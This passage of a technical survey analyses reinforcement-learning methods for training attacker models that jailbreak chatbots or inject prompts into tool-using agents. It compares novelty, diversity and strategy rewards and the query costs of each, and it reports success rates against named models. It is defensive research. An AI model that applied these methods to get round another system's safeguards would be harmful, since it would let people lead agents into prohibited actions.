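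In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the bonus considerably reduced overlap in wording. The two experiments used very different attackers and measured variety over different sets of texts. Hong and colleagues sampled successful attacks from all of training, while Bullwinkel and colleagues compared attacks on the same goal after training. Both found only a small change in meaning, which matters more to a developer looking for new weaknesses.

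The weight mattered less in the GPT-2 experiment than in work with larger models. Results were similar for weights below 1.0, and the success rate dropped considerably only at 1.0. The attacks were very short, which probably left less room for errors to accumulate.

Hong and colleagues also tried a simpler way to increase variety, which was to strengthen the KL penalty. This produced more varied attacks but fewer successful ones, and no strength they tried matched novelty rewards on both measures.

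The other was to raise the sampling *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 99% and 1% become 91% and 9%. Like the entropy bonus, this makes unlikely tokens more common whether or not they lead to anything useful. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 during training made the attacks more varied, but still far less varied than those of an attacker trained with novelty rewards at 0.7.

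When an attacker has found almost nothing, a small, capped entropy bonus is worth trying, and a fall in entropy is a useful warning that the search may be about to stop. When most attacks already succeed, high token entropy is little evidence that they succeed for different reasons. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training the attacker with several sets of instructions, each describing a different strategy, or rewarding it for strategies absent from its other attempts. Both methods require someone to decide which differences between attacks matter, whereas an entropy bonus rewards randomness in token choice whether or not it produces a different strategy.

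## Rewards for novelty and for covering different goals

A novelty reward, unlike an entropy bonus, depends on a record of past attacks. In one simple form, the reward is 1 minus the new attack's similarity to the closest attack on record.

Suppose the attacker finds that the car chatbot obeys requests made in the name of the site's owner. The first such request resembles nothing on record and earns a novelty reward of 1. A second version with a similarity of 0.9 to the first earns 0.1, and an exact copy earns nothing. A request in rhyme, with a similarity of 0.4, earns 0.6, but later rhymes earn less because the first one is now on record. If the attacker kept alternating between these two strategies, its novelty reward would fall toward zero.

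Because repeating an attack earns less reward, the attacker has to keep finding new ones, and by the end of training it may no longer produce its best attacks. A record of the attacks it wrote during training can then be more useful than the trained attacker. Hong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues measured success over everything their attackers wrote during training, whereas Beutel and colleagues tested the finished attackers, so the first two groups' success rates are not comparable with the third's.

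A memory can also make attacks less varied if the attacker copies from it. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attacker that looks up strategies that worked earlier in training and adapts them. The lookup can return the same few high-scoring strategies at every step. Adding some randomly chosen strategies from the memory to the results made the attacks more varied and more successful.

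### Distance from everything written before

Hong and colleagues took the idea of a novelty reward from research on *curiosity* in reinforcement learning, which trains agents to seek out situations they have not yet met. Their method, curiosity-driven red teaming, maximizes

*J* = E[ *R*(*x*) − *c* log π(*x*) + λ₁ *B*₁(*x*) + λ₂ *B*₂(*x*) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The judge's score, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty are the same as before. The two new terms compare the attack with the set *X* of all attacks written so far:

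*B*₁(*x*) = −Σₙ SelfBLEU(*x*, *n*)

*B*₂(*x*) = −Σ cos( φ(*x*), φ(*x*′) ), summed over every *x*′ in *X*

The first term penalizes shared wording by measuring, for each length *n*, how many of the attack's *n*-word sequences also occur in earlier attacks. Replacing words with synonyms is enough to avoid this penalty. The second term is meant to catch such rewording by penalizing the attack when its embedding φ points in the same direction as those of earlier attacks.

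On the film-review task, the curiosity-trained attacker drew about as many toxic replies as one trained on the judge's score alone, and its attacks were considerably more varied. Against two chatbots, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly, its attacks were both more varied and more successful. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective attacks are harder to find against these chatbots, so exploration also helps the attacker succeed.

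The word-overlap term increased variety as measured by embedding distance as well as by Self-BLEU, its own measure. However, Hong and colleagues also rewarded the attacker for these two quantities, so an attacker that had learned to satisfy the measures without finding new weaknesses would have scored equally well.

Hong and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one by Casper and colleagues (2023), which rewards varied replies from the target instead of varied attacks. The earlier method succeeded about as often against the chatbots but produced less varied attacks. Hong and colleagues argue that an attacker can get varied replies from attacks it has already tried. That is true, but a developer may care more about finding varied failures than varied attacks, and this comparison measured variety only in the attacks.

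If the weights λ₁ and λ₂ are too high, the attacker learns to write odd texts that earn the novelty reward instead of attacks that succeed. This can happen because the reward terms are added together, so a failed attack can still earn the full novelty reward. Hong and colleagues used the same weights in all their experiments but warn that the right values may depend on the target and the task.

### How an outlier stays novel

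Zhao and colleagues found a flaw in the embedding term, which they analyze as an average over the record. As the record grows, each new attack changes the average less. If the record holds *t* attacks and the attacker repeats its last one, the reward falls by at most 2/(*t* + 1), or 0.00002 after 100,000 attacks.

An unusual attack can therefore keep getting a higher reward than a typical one for a long time. Suppose the record contains 10,000 attacks. A typical new attack has a similarity of 0.5 to each of them, and an outlier has a similarity of 0.1. The outlier starts with a reward of −0.1, compared with −0.5 for a typical attack. The attacker can write it about 4,400 times before its reward drops to the level of a typical attack.

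The average also rewards movement in only one direction, directly away from the record's mean embedding. When all embeddings have the same length, an attack's average similarity to the record depends only on how far the attack points along that mean, so the attacker gains nothing by spreading out perpendicular to it. In Zhao and colleagues' plots of the embeddings, attacks from the curiosity method extended mostly in one direction, which is consistent with this.

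They fix this by comparing each attack only with its 16 nearest neighbors in the record. In the example, the outlier's reward falls from −0.1 to −1, the lowest possible value, after 16 copies. The word-overlap term doesn't need this change because it already uses the closest match to each sequence of words.

### Rewarding rare tokens

A novelty reward for the whole text arrives only after the attacker has finished writing. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CALM*, reward each token separately, which gives the attacker a signal at every step even if no attack has yet succeeded. The bonus for a token with embedding *h* is

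‖ψ₁(*h*) − *g*₁(*h*)‖ × ‖ψ₂(*h*) − *g*₂(*h*)‖

Here *g*₁ and *g*₂ are networks with fixed random weights, and ψ₁ and ψ₂ learn to imitate them on the tokens that the attacker uses. The imitation error is small for familiar tokens and large for rare ones, so it tracks what the attacker has used before without storing any text. One imitator keeps learning throughout training, while the other is reset at each update. A token therefore gets the largest reward if it is rare both in the attacker's whole history and in its recent output.

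In one test, a GPT-2 attacker had to write prompts that contained no offensive words but led a target model to continue with offensive words about a US senator. CALM outperformed the other methods by more than 35% with GPT-2 as the target and by more than 50% with Llama 3. Its success rate against Llama 3 passed 80% after about 15,000 queries. The curiosity method did worse than training on the judge's score alone, which suggests that its sentence-level rewards can hinder the attacker on hard tasks.

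The test reported only how often attacks worked, so these results support CALM as a way to find successful attacks but give little evidence about their variety. The bonus also ignores context, so it rewards strange tokens even in a strategy the attacker has already used and adds nothing for a new strategy in ordinary words. In a related task, getting the target to name a senator, some of the printed attacks contain fragments of words run together into nonsense, and another already includes the surname that the target then repeats.

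### Success as a requirement

Zhao and colleagues' method, DiveR-CT, combines the nearest-neighbor reward with their requirement that the average score reach a threshold, *d*. A second condition keeps the text readable. Leaving that one aside, training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[ *N*(*x*) ] + λ ( E[ *R*(*x*) ] − *d* )

where *N* combines the novelty terms with the entropy bonus and the KL penalty. The weight λ is not fixed. It rises whenever the average score is below *d* and falls whenever the score is above it. With *d* = 0.7, an attacker whose average score is 0.5 comes under growing pressure to succeed, and one whose average is 0.8 can spend more of its effort on variety.

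Both the attacker and the target were small GPT-2 models, and each run produced about 512,000 attacks. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the curiosity method's weight on success so that the two methods could be compared at similar success rates:

| Method | Successful attacks | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score only | 89% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Curiosity | 87% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
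| DiveR-CT, *d* = 0.9 | 87% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Curiosity, lower weight on success | 69% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, *d* = 0.7 | 69% | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Curiosity, lowest weight on success | 44% | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, *d* = 0.5 | 49% | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Variety of wording is 1 minus Self-BLEU, and variety of meaning is the average distance between embeddings. Both are calculated over successful attacks only. Most of the improvement over plain reinforcement learning comes from having a novelty reward. DiveR-CT further increases variety of wording, clearly so at the highest success rate, but increases variety of meaning only slightly. Another measure estimates the number of distinct attacks in a sample. On that measure, DiveR-CT's output was about one and a half times as varied as the curiosity method's at each success-rate level. Adding the nearest-neighbor reward to the curiosity method closed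 somewhat less than half of that gap.

The threshold is also easier to set than a weight. Thresholds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 gave success rates of 87%, 69% and 49%. The method's success rate stayed steady against the stronger chatbots Llama 2 and Llama 3, while the curiosity method's success rate fell sharply.

But those successes are doubtful. The paper's examples include a sarcastic reply about zombies that the judge scored as 99% toxic. When the judge's score was its only reward, the attacker got a 79% toxicity score for a polite refusal to define an insult.

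Because the threshold applies to the average, the objective allows an attacker to meet a threshold of 0.7 by writing one reliable attack 70% of the time and novel texts that all fail the other 30%. The nearest-neighbor reward discourages this by penalizing the repeated attack, and the measures in the table would reveal it because they exclude failed attacks.

The printed attacks also show how novelty rewards change the text. Many of the curiosity attacker's samples repeat the same accusing question about different groups, with words hyphenated into compounds that no earlier attack contained. DiveR-CT's samples are longer and use more approaches, such as requests for satire or song lyrics, but some of their variety also comes from absurd details.

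### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, learn to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. If there were only three possible attacks, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the network would write them 45%, 40% and 15% of the time. This encourages variety without a record of past attacks in the reward.

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* applies this to attackers. The reward multiplies two factors:

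*R*(*x*) = exp( E[ log *p* ] / β ) × π₀(*x*)^(1/γ)

Here *p* is the judge's probability that the reply is toxic, averaged as a logarithm over several replies, and π₀ is the reference model, which favors natural text. The constants β and γ set how strongly each factor counts. Training minimizes

( log *Z* + log π(*x*) − log *R*(*x*) )²

where *Z* is a number that the attacker learns along with its weights. The loss is zero for every attack only if π(*x*) = *R*(*x*)/*Z*, which is the intended proportion. If the attacker writes a successful attack more often than its reward justifies, this loss makes the attack less likely. Under a policy gradient, the same attack would become more likely for as long as it beat the baseline.

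Proportional sampling can still produce little variety, depending on the constants. With β = 0.1, the first factor is roughly *p* to the tenth power. If three equally natural texts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their shares of the samples are then 76%, 24% and almost zero.

The paper notes that for sequences such as text, flow networks are equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. When γ = 1, the target distribution is exactly the best policy for the reward log *p* under a KL penalty of strength β. It therefore favors text that is likely under the reference model and strategies that can be worded in many ways.

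The difference lies more in how the attacker learns. The loss is valid for text from any source, so half the training examples come from a store of earlier attacks. An attack that the attacker now rarely generates can therefore still influence training. The other half are new, and the attacker generates some of them at randomly chosen temperatures between 0.5 and 2.

The two factors were hard to balance. The paper gives three grammatical attacks with toxicity scores close to the maximum. The logarithm of the reference model's factor was about −26 for the shortest attack and about −83 and −88 for the others. The network should therefore write the shortest attack more than a septillion times as often as either of the other two, although all three work. Lowering β gives toxicity more weight, but the attacker may then exploit flaws in the classifier with unnatural text.

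To fix this, the software saves every attack from the first stage that is toxic and natural enough, then runs a second stage that trains the original model to imitate the saved set. All saved attacks count equally, so small differences in reward no longer matter. The second stage takes less than 5% of the training time. However, a strategy with a thousand versions in the set still has a thousand times the weight of a strategy with only one.

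The resulting attackers produced more varied and more effective attacks than the curiosity method's, and these attacks also worked on other targets. Zhao and colleagues object that the method depends on an initial collection of 3,003 handwritten toxic prompts and does not reward searching for kinds of attack missing from it. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) has since used the approach to train an attacker that writes in Turkish.

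### Giving the attacker different goals

In the methods so far, the attacker chooses its own goals. Beutel and colleagues instead use one model to supply varied goals and train the attacker to achieve whichever goal it receives.

A language model invented the goals for prompt injection, and for jailbreaks it converted conversations from an existing dataset of human red teaming into 5,000 training goals and 654 test goals. The model was told to write narrow tests, so a request about embezzlement had to produce a test for explaining embezzlement rather than one for explaining how to commit a crime. The converted requests rarely work as attacks, but they don't need to, because the attacker learns to make attacks effective during training.

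On its first attempt, the attacker gets a higher reward when the embedding of its text is more similar to that of the plain example that comes with its goal. The examples differ, so an attacker that stays close to them cannot write the same text for every goal. In Beutel and colleagues' follow-up experiments, this similarity term increased variety more than the goal-specific tests did.

Even so, the attacker tended to use the same few styles for all its goals. Beutel and colleagues therefore gave it five attempts at each goal during training. Before each new attempt, it could see its earlier attacks and whether each had worked. From the second attempt on, it earned a diversity reward of 1 minus the new attack's similarity to the closest earlier one.

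Ordinary embeddings measure style poorly here because all five attempts concern the same goal. Suppose each embedding has length 1, with a goal component of 0.9 and a perpendicular style component of about 0.44. Two attacks with the same goal and unrelated styles have a similarity of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the second earns only 0.19 for changing its style. Keeping the style but switching to an unrelated goal would give a similarity of 0.19 and earn 0.81, so the reward would push the attacker to abandon the goal.

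The full version of the method removes the goal component first:

1. The software computes embeddings for the example attacks of all the goals in the batch.
2. It finds the subspace that they span, meaning every direction that some combination of them can produce.
3. It subtracts from each attempt's embedding the part that lies in this subspace.
4. It calculates the diversity reward from what is left.

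In the simplified example, the attack with an unrelated style now earns the full reward of 1, and the attack that changes only its goal earns 0. In practice, the subtraction separates style from goal less completely. If the examples share a style, subtracting them also removes that style, and the attacker earns no reward for varying it.

The total reward multiplies the score for success by the terms for similarity, diversity and length. The similarity term applies only to the first attempt and the diversity term only to later ones. If one attack scores 1.0 for success and 0.1 for diversity, and another scores 0.5 for each, adding the scores would favor the first attack (1.1 to 1.0), but multiplying them favors the second (0.25 to 0.10). Multiplying also means that a novel attack that fails earns almost nothing, unlike in the curiosity method.

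Beutel and colleagues trained attackers the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, with three runs of each method. This table gives the jailbreak results, averaged over ten attempts per goal, with the spread across runs:

| Method | Success | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker with an example | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Moderation score only | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |
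| Curiosity | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Goals and examples, trained on one attempt | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Repeated attempts | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 |
| Repeated attempts, goal component removed | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |

Training with goals and examples made the attacks far more varied than training on the moderation score alone, and reduced success only slightly. Repeated attempts probably added some variety, and removing the goal component probably increased variety of style, but three runs are too few to say much about the smaller differences. The success column counts any reply that the moderation model flagged, and these attackers mostly ignored their assigned goals.

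The curiosity method's runs had very different outcomes, with a spread of 0.42. Its success was high on the first attempt and then dropped, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because only the last two methods had trained on a series of attempts. However, Beutel and colleagues read the curiosity attacks and found them "fairly uniform to the human eye", despite their seemingly high diversity score.

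The prompt injection task is a cleaner test because meeting the goal was the only way to succeed. Training on repeated attempts raised success from 0.32 to 0.42 but lowered style diversity from 0.56 to 0.50. Removing the goal component raised style diversity to 0.62, with success at 0.35. Overall diversity was about 0.20 in all three cases. Most of the variety evidently came from the goals, and removing the goal component added a little variety in style.

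During development, the attacker learned that adding arbitrary text could make any attack look different, which is one reason for the length penalty. A subtler loophole remains because the memory covers only the current series of attempts and starts empty for each new goal. An attacker could learn five styles, use them in the same order for every goal, and earn the full diversity reward without searching for a sixth.

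### Filling a grid

*Quality-diversity search* avoids this kind of repetition by keeping one permanent archive. In Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, the archive is a grid whose axes might be the type of harm and the style of attack. The program picks an attack from the archive and has a language model modify it. The new version goes into the cell for its type and style if it works better than the attack already there, so many versions of one attack can fill only one cell. No model's weights change, so each new target needs another search, and He and colleagues consider such searches to require too much computation for producing thousands of training attacks. People also have to design the grid, and the search can't reward a new kind of attack that has no cell. Zhao and colleagues note that Rainbow Teaming needs categories from experts, carefully written instructions for the models that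 modify and judge attacks, and human-written attacks to start from.

### A growing dictionary of strategies

PIPETTE, the method of He and colleagues, tries to reward new strategies without fixing a list of them in advance. It responds to a failure in RL-Hammer, which had experimented with rewards for low word overlap and for distance between embeddings. The attacker earned these rewards by changing capitalization, rewording sentences and adding irrelevant text at the start, without changing its strategy.

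PIPETTE therefore compares explanations of the attacks instead of the attacks themselves. The procedure has several steps:

1. For each successful attack, a language model writes one or more short explanations of how the text redirects the target, leaving out details of the task.
2. An algorithm takes the embeddings of these explanations and finds 32 basic components that can reconstruct all of them, using only a few components for each. These components form the dictionary.
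3. A language model gives each component a name and a description, and the software merges near-duplicates.
4. When a new attack succeeds, the software finds the five dictionary entries that best match each explanation. Another language model grades from 1 to 5 how fully those entries explain the attack. The software converts the grade to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages it over the attack's explanations.

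If *E* is the resulting score, the strategy reward is 1 − *E* for a successful attack and 0 for a failure. Familiar strategies therefore get almost no reward, and gibberish gets none because it fails.

The software rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps from its old entries and any new explanations that scored below 0.5. Without updates, the attacker could find one strategy missing from the dictionary and repeat it for the rest of training. If the dictionary covered only recent attacks, the attacker could return to strategies that had dropped out. At 72 attacks per step, the attacker can still write up to 1,800 versions of a new strategy between updates.

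Training standardizes the strategy reward separately from the success reward and gives it half the weight. This matters most when attacks work well. If all six attacks in a group succeed, ordinary GRPO learns nothing from them. But if one of the six uses a new strategy and the others use a familiar one, the strategy reward gives the new one an advantage of +2.24 before weighting. The strategy reward therefore keeps encouraging variety after attacks succeed, when *PISmith*'s entropy bonus is weakest. However, as with GDPO, standardization also magnifies small errors by the grader.

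As in their comparison of RL-Hammer and *PISmith*, He and colleagues trained models to resist the attacks. They then measured how often the most successful of three unseen attack methods got through on 40 test cases:

| Model and type of defensive training | RL-Hammer's attacks | *PISmith*'s attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
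| Qwen, 4 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PIPETTE's attacks were the best training material in all four rows. The attacker also succeeded at least once on more of the training tasks than the other attackers did, including 70.5% against the Qwen model, so searching for new strategies did not reduce its successes. Some of the gaps are small, however, such as the one between 20.0% and 27.5%, which is a difference of three test cases.

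No experiment removes the strategy reward and leaves the rest of the attacker unchanged. PIPETTE's only ablation is of its defensive training, where the success rate of one type of attack fell from 46.2% to 3.6% with a simple reward, to 2.4% with added reasoning checks, and to 1.4% with feedback on individual tokens. All three versions trained on the same attacks, so comparing them does not test the strategy reward. PIPETTE's attacker also collected more attacks than its rivals and used smaller groups, so although the results fit the claim that rewarding strategies helps, they do not isolate the reward's effect.

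The strategy reward also has loopholes. An attack might work through a familiar strategy and include a new one that contributes nothing. If the grader rates the first as fully explained and the second as not explained at all, the average is 0.5 and the attack earns half the strategy reward. The model that writes the explanations has only 1.7 billion parameters and has to read prompt injections to describe them. It is instructed not to obey them, but an attacker could still be rewarded for texts that confuse it. He and colleagues have not checked the grader against human labels.

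### What counts as different

All of these rewards need some definition of difference, and each definition makes some changes cheap. Suppose an attack on the car chatbot succeeds by using the site owner's name, and the attacker then changes it in one of four ways. The rewards would probably respond as follows:

| Change to the attack | Word overlap | Embedding of the whole text | Embedding without the goal | Strategy dictionary |
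|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms throughout | Large reward | Small | Small | None |
| An added paragraph about the weather | Large | Large | Large | None |
| The same strategy with another goal | Moderate | Large | Small | None |
| A new strategy in nearly the same words | Small | Small | Moderate | Large |

A developer most wants to see the last change, but only the dictionary clearly favors it. *CoFiBreak* (2026) also finds that an attack's goal distorts embedding distance, and it rewards variety in strategies too. Its attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest competing method. However, it relies on a list of strategies that it cannot add to during training.

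The people who write a fixed list decide what counts as different, and anyone can read the list and object. With embeddings, what counts as different depends on the data and training of a model usually built for another purpose, such as search. PIPETTE's dictionary grows by itself, but its designers chose the number of components and wrote the instructions for the model that explains attacks and the model that grades them. Stricter instructions would split one strategy into several, and the attacker could then earn rewards for distinctions that no developer cares about.

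The judge also limits which attacks the search finds, because a failure that the judge doesn't detect can't earn a reward for success. When Zhao and colleagues replaced their toxicity classifier with one that covered more kinds of harm, DiveR-CT began to produce attacks related to computer security. The other methods, which had weaker incentives for variety, continued to find much the same attacks as before.

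For a developer who wants to fix a model, two attacks are different if fixing one leaves the other working. The developer could train a copy of the target to resist the attacks already found, rewarding only attacks that still succeed against the copy. Rewording or padding a known attack would then earn no reward unless it got past the fix. However, the copy would need frequent retraining, and as it became more robust, fewer attacks would succeed, so the red-teamer would have fewer rewards to learn from.

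## The cost of learning from few successes

A target that resists most attacks gives the attacker little to learn from. Each failed attack still takes a query to the target and usually a call to the judge. *Sample efficiency* here means the number of target queries and judge calls per useful finding, where a useful finding is a real failure the search has not already found.

### Training queries and attack queries

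If training takes *T* queries, and the trained attacker later writes *n* attacks that take *q* queries each, then

queries per finding = (*T* + *nq*) / *U*

where *U* is the number of useful findings from training and later attacks together. The same formula works for judge calls. A figure that covers only the later attacks treats training as free.

Training is often the larger part. In each of Tava's runs, the attacker wrote 36,864 training attacks (1,536 for each of 24 updates), and each one needed a reply from the target and a verdict from the judge. Between 17.3% and 33.5% of these attacks succeeded, so a success took three to six queries on average. A useful finding took more, because the attacks became increasingly alike. Measuring progress added 5,824 attacks per run. To keep training stable, Tava used at most 512 of the 1,536 attacks in each update. The rest affected the attacker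 only through their group's average.

Multi-turn conversations multiply the number of queries, since every turn needs a reply and a score. Bullwinkel and colleagues save some queries by ending a conversation as soon as the attack reward passes 0.9.

### When a group contains no success

Since GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal, the cost of training depends on how often a group contains both a success and a failure. If each of *G* attacks succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of this is

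1 − (1 − *p*)ᴳ − *p*ᴳ

| Success rate of each attack | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 4.2% | 29% | 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |

At a success rate of 1%, about 85 of every 100 groups of 16 contain no success and are wasted. Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but they don't reduce the average number of queries per success. Finding a group with a signal takes about 103 queries with groups of 8, 108 with groups of 16 and 135 with groups of 64.

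In the first three updates of Tava's runs, the median success rate was 4.2%. At that rate, the formula predicts a signal in 50% of groups, but 39% had one. By the last three updates, the success rate had risen to 40.1% and 89% of groups had a signal, although the formula predicts almost 100%.

Uneven difficulty can explain both gaps. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time on four-fifths of the goals and 13% of the time on the rest. The average is still 4.2%, but only 40% of groups contain a signal, because many of the successes on easier goals fall in groups that already have one. Late in training, all 16 attacks may succeed on some goals and all 16 may still fail on others. Similar attacks can also lower the share of groups with a signal, since they tend to succeed or fail together. Tava's figures don't separate these causes.

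Sometimes the target is unable to do what the attacker wants. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested prompt injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplaces for AI agents that use tools. They left out one of its four sets of tasks because the agent failed at both the user's task and the attacker's in 52.9% of cases. Queries on that set would have revealed little about the agent's defenses.

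In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) filtered their tasks for the same reason. They trained an attacker called Slingshot to talk an agent into using its tools for prohibited actions. Before training, they made 100 attempts at each of 575 candidate tasks and kept those on which the agent usually refused, rather than failing through confusion. The filtering alone took 57,500 conversations.

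### Warm starts and easier targets

The most direct remedy is to start with an attacker that already succeeds sometimes. Raising the success rate from 1% to 10% increases the share of useful groups from 15% to 81%. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) describes an attacker that first imitates example attacks, then trains for variety, and finally trains on a curriculum to make its attacks stronger.

Imitation biases the search toward the strategies in the examples. At first, the attacker rarely tries a strategy missing from them, so training rarely rewards it, even if it works. Examples in the attacker's instructions can have a similar effect. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) found that one odd pattern of words recurred in their attacks, and they traced it to such examples. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pattern worked on up to 70 combinations of user task and attack goal. Counting each success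 as a separate finding would give up to 70 findings, even though a developer might need only one fix.

The attacker can also start with an easier version of the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues first train their attacker to write single messages, which teaches it to stop refusing the task. They then train it on conversations, and finally against a target that is learning to resist. Without the earlier stages, the target could become too strong before the attacker had learned much.

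An attacker succeeds more often against an easier target, but it can become very good at exploiting a weakness that the real target doesn't have, and by then it may have stopped trying anything else. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that training single-message and conversational attackers against a relatively strong target, GPT-4.1, produced attacks that worked better on unseen models. The best starting target is probably a strong model that still fails often enough for the attacker to learn from its successes.

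*Climbing the Hill* (2026) also uses the choice of targets to supply the first rewards. Its instructions don't suggest a strategy to the attacker, so the attacker learns its strategies from the rewards. The choice of early targets is therefore especially important, because their weaknesses determine which strategies earn rewards first.

### Several targets at once

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) presents RL-Hammer, which uses GRPO to train the attacker against a weak and a strong target together. An attack that beats only the weak target still earns some reward.

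Suppose the reward is the share of two targets that an attack beats, and attacks succeed 1% of the time on the strong target and 30% of the time on the weak one. Almost every group of 16 attacks then provides a learning signal, compared with 15% of groups when only the strong target is used. But nearly all of that signal comes from the weak target, so the method helps against the strong one only if the two share weaknesses. Each attack also takes two queries instead of one.

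*PISmith* reports that RL-Hammer still performs poorly on difficult benchmarks, and suggests this may be because the two targets give mismatched signals. Chen and colleagues object that an outside attacker rarely has a weaker version of the target to train on. This objection hardly applies to a developer, who can create a weaker version by switching off some of the defenses.

Nellessen and Kachman trained Slingshot in equal proportions against two versions of the same model, one with ordinary instructions and one told to be vigilant about security. Because both versions used the same underlying model, their weaknesses were probably more similar than those of two unrelated models.

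### Partial credit for failed attacks

A graded reward can distinguish between attacks that all fail. In Slingshot, a judge scores how coherent and well executed each attack is, whether or not it works. An attacker trained with this score succeeded on 67.0% of difficult test tasks, compared with 58.5% for one trained without it. However, one of the two trained on conversations and the other on single messages, so the judge's score may not account for the whole gap.

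Slingshot's reward is biased toward attacks that the judge scores highly for quality. It adds the quality score, from 0 to 1, to a reward of 1 for success, then halves the total if the target refused at any point. A failed attack with a quality score of 0.9 and no refusal therefore receives 0.9, more than the 0.6 given to a successful attack with a quality score of 0.2 and an initial refusal.

Chen and colleagues' method, AutoInject, uses comparisons instead. A language model reads each new attack alongside the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more likely to succeed. The weight on this comparison changes during training so that the comparison doesn't dominate once attacks begin to succeed.

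They tested the parts of the method on AgentDojo's banking tasks:

| Version | Success on GPT-4.1-nano | Success on GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without comparisons | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without training the attacker | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

An untrained attacker with enough attempts did nearly as well as the full method on the easier target. On the harder target, training and comparisons each helped a lot, and combining them worked best. But a comparison is only a guess about what will work, so a strange attack that the comparing model rates as hopeless gets little credit until it succeeds.

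### Reusing and amplifying successes

Successful attacks are rare and take many queries to find, so it makes sense to use them more than once. AutoInject keeps its best attack and compares new ones against it, and the GFlowNet attackers described earlier train partly on stored attacks. Reuse saves queries but biases the search toward whatever the attacker found first. A stored attack may also stop working if the target changes.

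*PISmith* can give rare successes a lot of extra weight. If one of 15 attacks succeeds, GRPO gives the success an advantage of +3.74 and each failure −0.27, so the 15 advantages sum to zero. With a maximum multiplier of 5 and a threshold of 0.5, *PISmith* raises the success's advantage to about +16.7. The sum is then well above zero, so training also reinforces wording that the success shared with the failures. The extra weight speeds up learning, but it also makes an accidental feature of one lucky attack more likely to spread.

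### What Slingshot's 1.3 attempts leave out

Nellessen and Kachman report that training cut the expected number of attempts to first success from 52.3 to 1.3. The successes are fairly reliable, since a program checks whether the agent carried out the prohibited action. But the figure covers only tasks with at least one success in 100 attempts.

Slingshot succeeded on 67.0% of attempts across 41 test tasks, compared with 1.7% for the untrained attacker. Given ten attempts per task, it solved 80.4% of them. The solved tasks took an average of 1.3 attempts, so few of them can have had low success rates. Slingshot therefore probably solved about 33 tasks easily and failed all 100 attempts on each of the other eight. But the test set included only tasks on which the untrained attacker had succeeded at least once during filtering, so training apparently made Slingshot much better at most tasks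 and worse at a few.

The figure also leaves out the cost of training:

| Stage | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Filtering 575 tasks, 100 attempts each | 57,500 |
| Training for 460 steps, 256 attempts each | 117,760 |
| Total before testing | 175,260 |

The attacker could send up to three messages in each training conversation, and the judge also scored the attacks. Training took about 156 GPU-hours.

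If Slingshot saves 51 attempts on each solved task, it must solve about 2,300 tasks to save as many conversations as its training used, or about 3,400 if filtering is included. The whole collection contains only 575 tasks. Giving the untrained attacker 100 attempts at each of the 41 test tasks would take 4,100 conversations, a small fraction of the number used in training. For this benchmark, Slingshot therefore used more queries than it saved. It could still be worthwhile for a developer who needs many thousands of attacks or can use it on other targets.

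Nellessen and Kachman tested it on other targets without further training:

| Target | Untrained, plain instructions | Untrained, instructions to attack | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B (used in training) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not reported | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
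| Claude Haiku 3 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The training carried over well to DeepSeek and partly to Gemini. On Gemini, Slingshot needed 6.4 attempts per solved task, almost as many as the untrained attacker with plain instructions (6.6). On the last three models, training made the attacker worse, so a developer testing those models would need to retrain it.

Slingshot's attacks also converged on short, command-like messages of about 70 tokens, even when the limit was 1,024. Separate training runs produced variants of the same approach. Nellessen and Kachman take this as evidence that breaking the target doesn't require elaborate persuasion. That is a fair conclusion, but it doesn't mean persuasion would fail, because the reward didn't encourage Slingshot to explore other approaches once short commands worked.

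### Training and search at equal budgets

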